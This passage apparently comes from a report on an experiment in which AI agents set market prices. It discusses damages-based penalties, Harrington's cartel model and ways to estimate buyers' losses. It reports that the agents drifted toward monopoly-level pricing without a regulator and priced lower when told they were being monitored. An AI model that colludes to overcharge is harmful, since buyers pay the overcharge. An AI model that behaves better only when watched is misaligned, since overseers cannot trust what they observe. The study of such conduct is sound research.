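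On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, agents with the cautious instructions averaged 0.57 without a regulator. A warning in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24, and the penalty lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level lowered prices even further, to below the new competitive level. Garra ran each version only seven times with one model, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

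The penalty follows a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington (2005). In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine doesn't change it. Damages of this kind resemble a Pigouvian tax.

To set such a penalty, the authority has to know the competitive price. Garra could calculate it because the demand formula and the costs were part of the experiment. A real authority would have to estimate both, and sellers would gain by overstating their costs. If costs rose and the authority didn't notice, it would fine sellers for competing normally.

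The buyers' loss is easier to estimate once the competitive price is known. When a seller raises its price by a cent, its buyers lose about a cent per unit sold, and the seller already knows how many units it sells. For a larger increase, the loss lies between the price rise times the units sold afterwards and the price rise times the units sold before. When both sellers raise their prices from $1.47 to $1.92, these limits are about $33 and $43 a round, and the actual loss is $38.80. But if the agents have charged high prices from the start, there are no earlier competitive sales to use, and the authority must work out what prices and sales would have been under competition.
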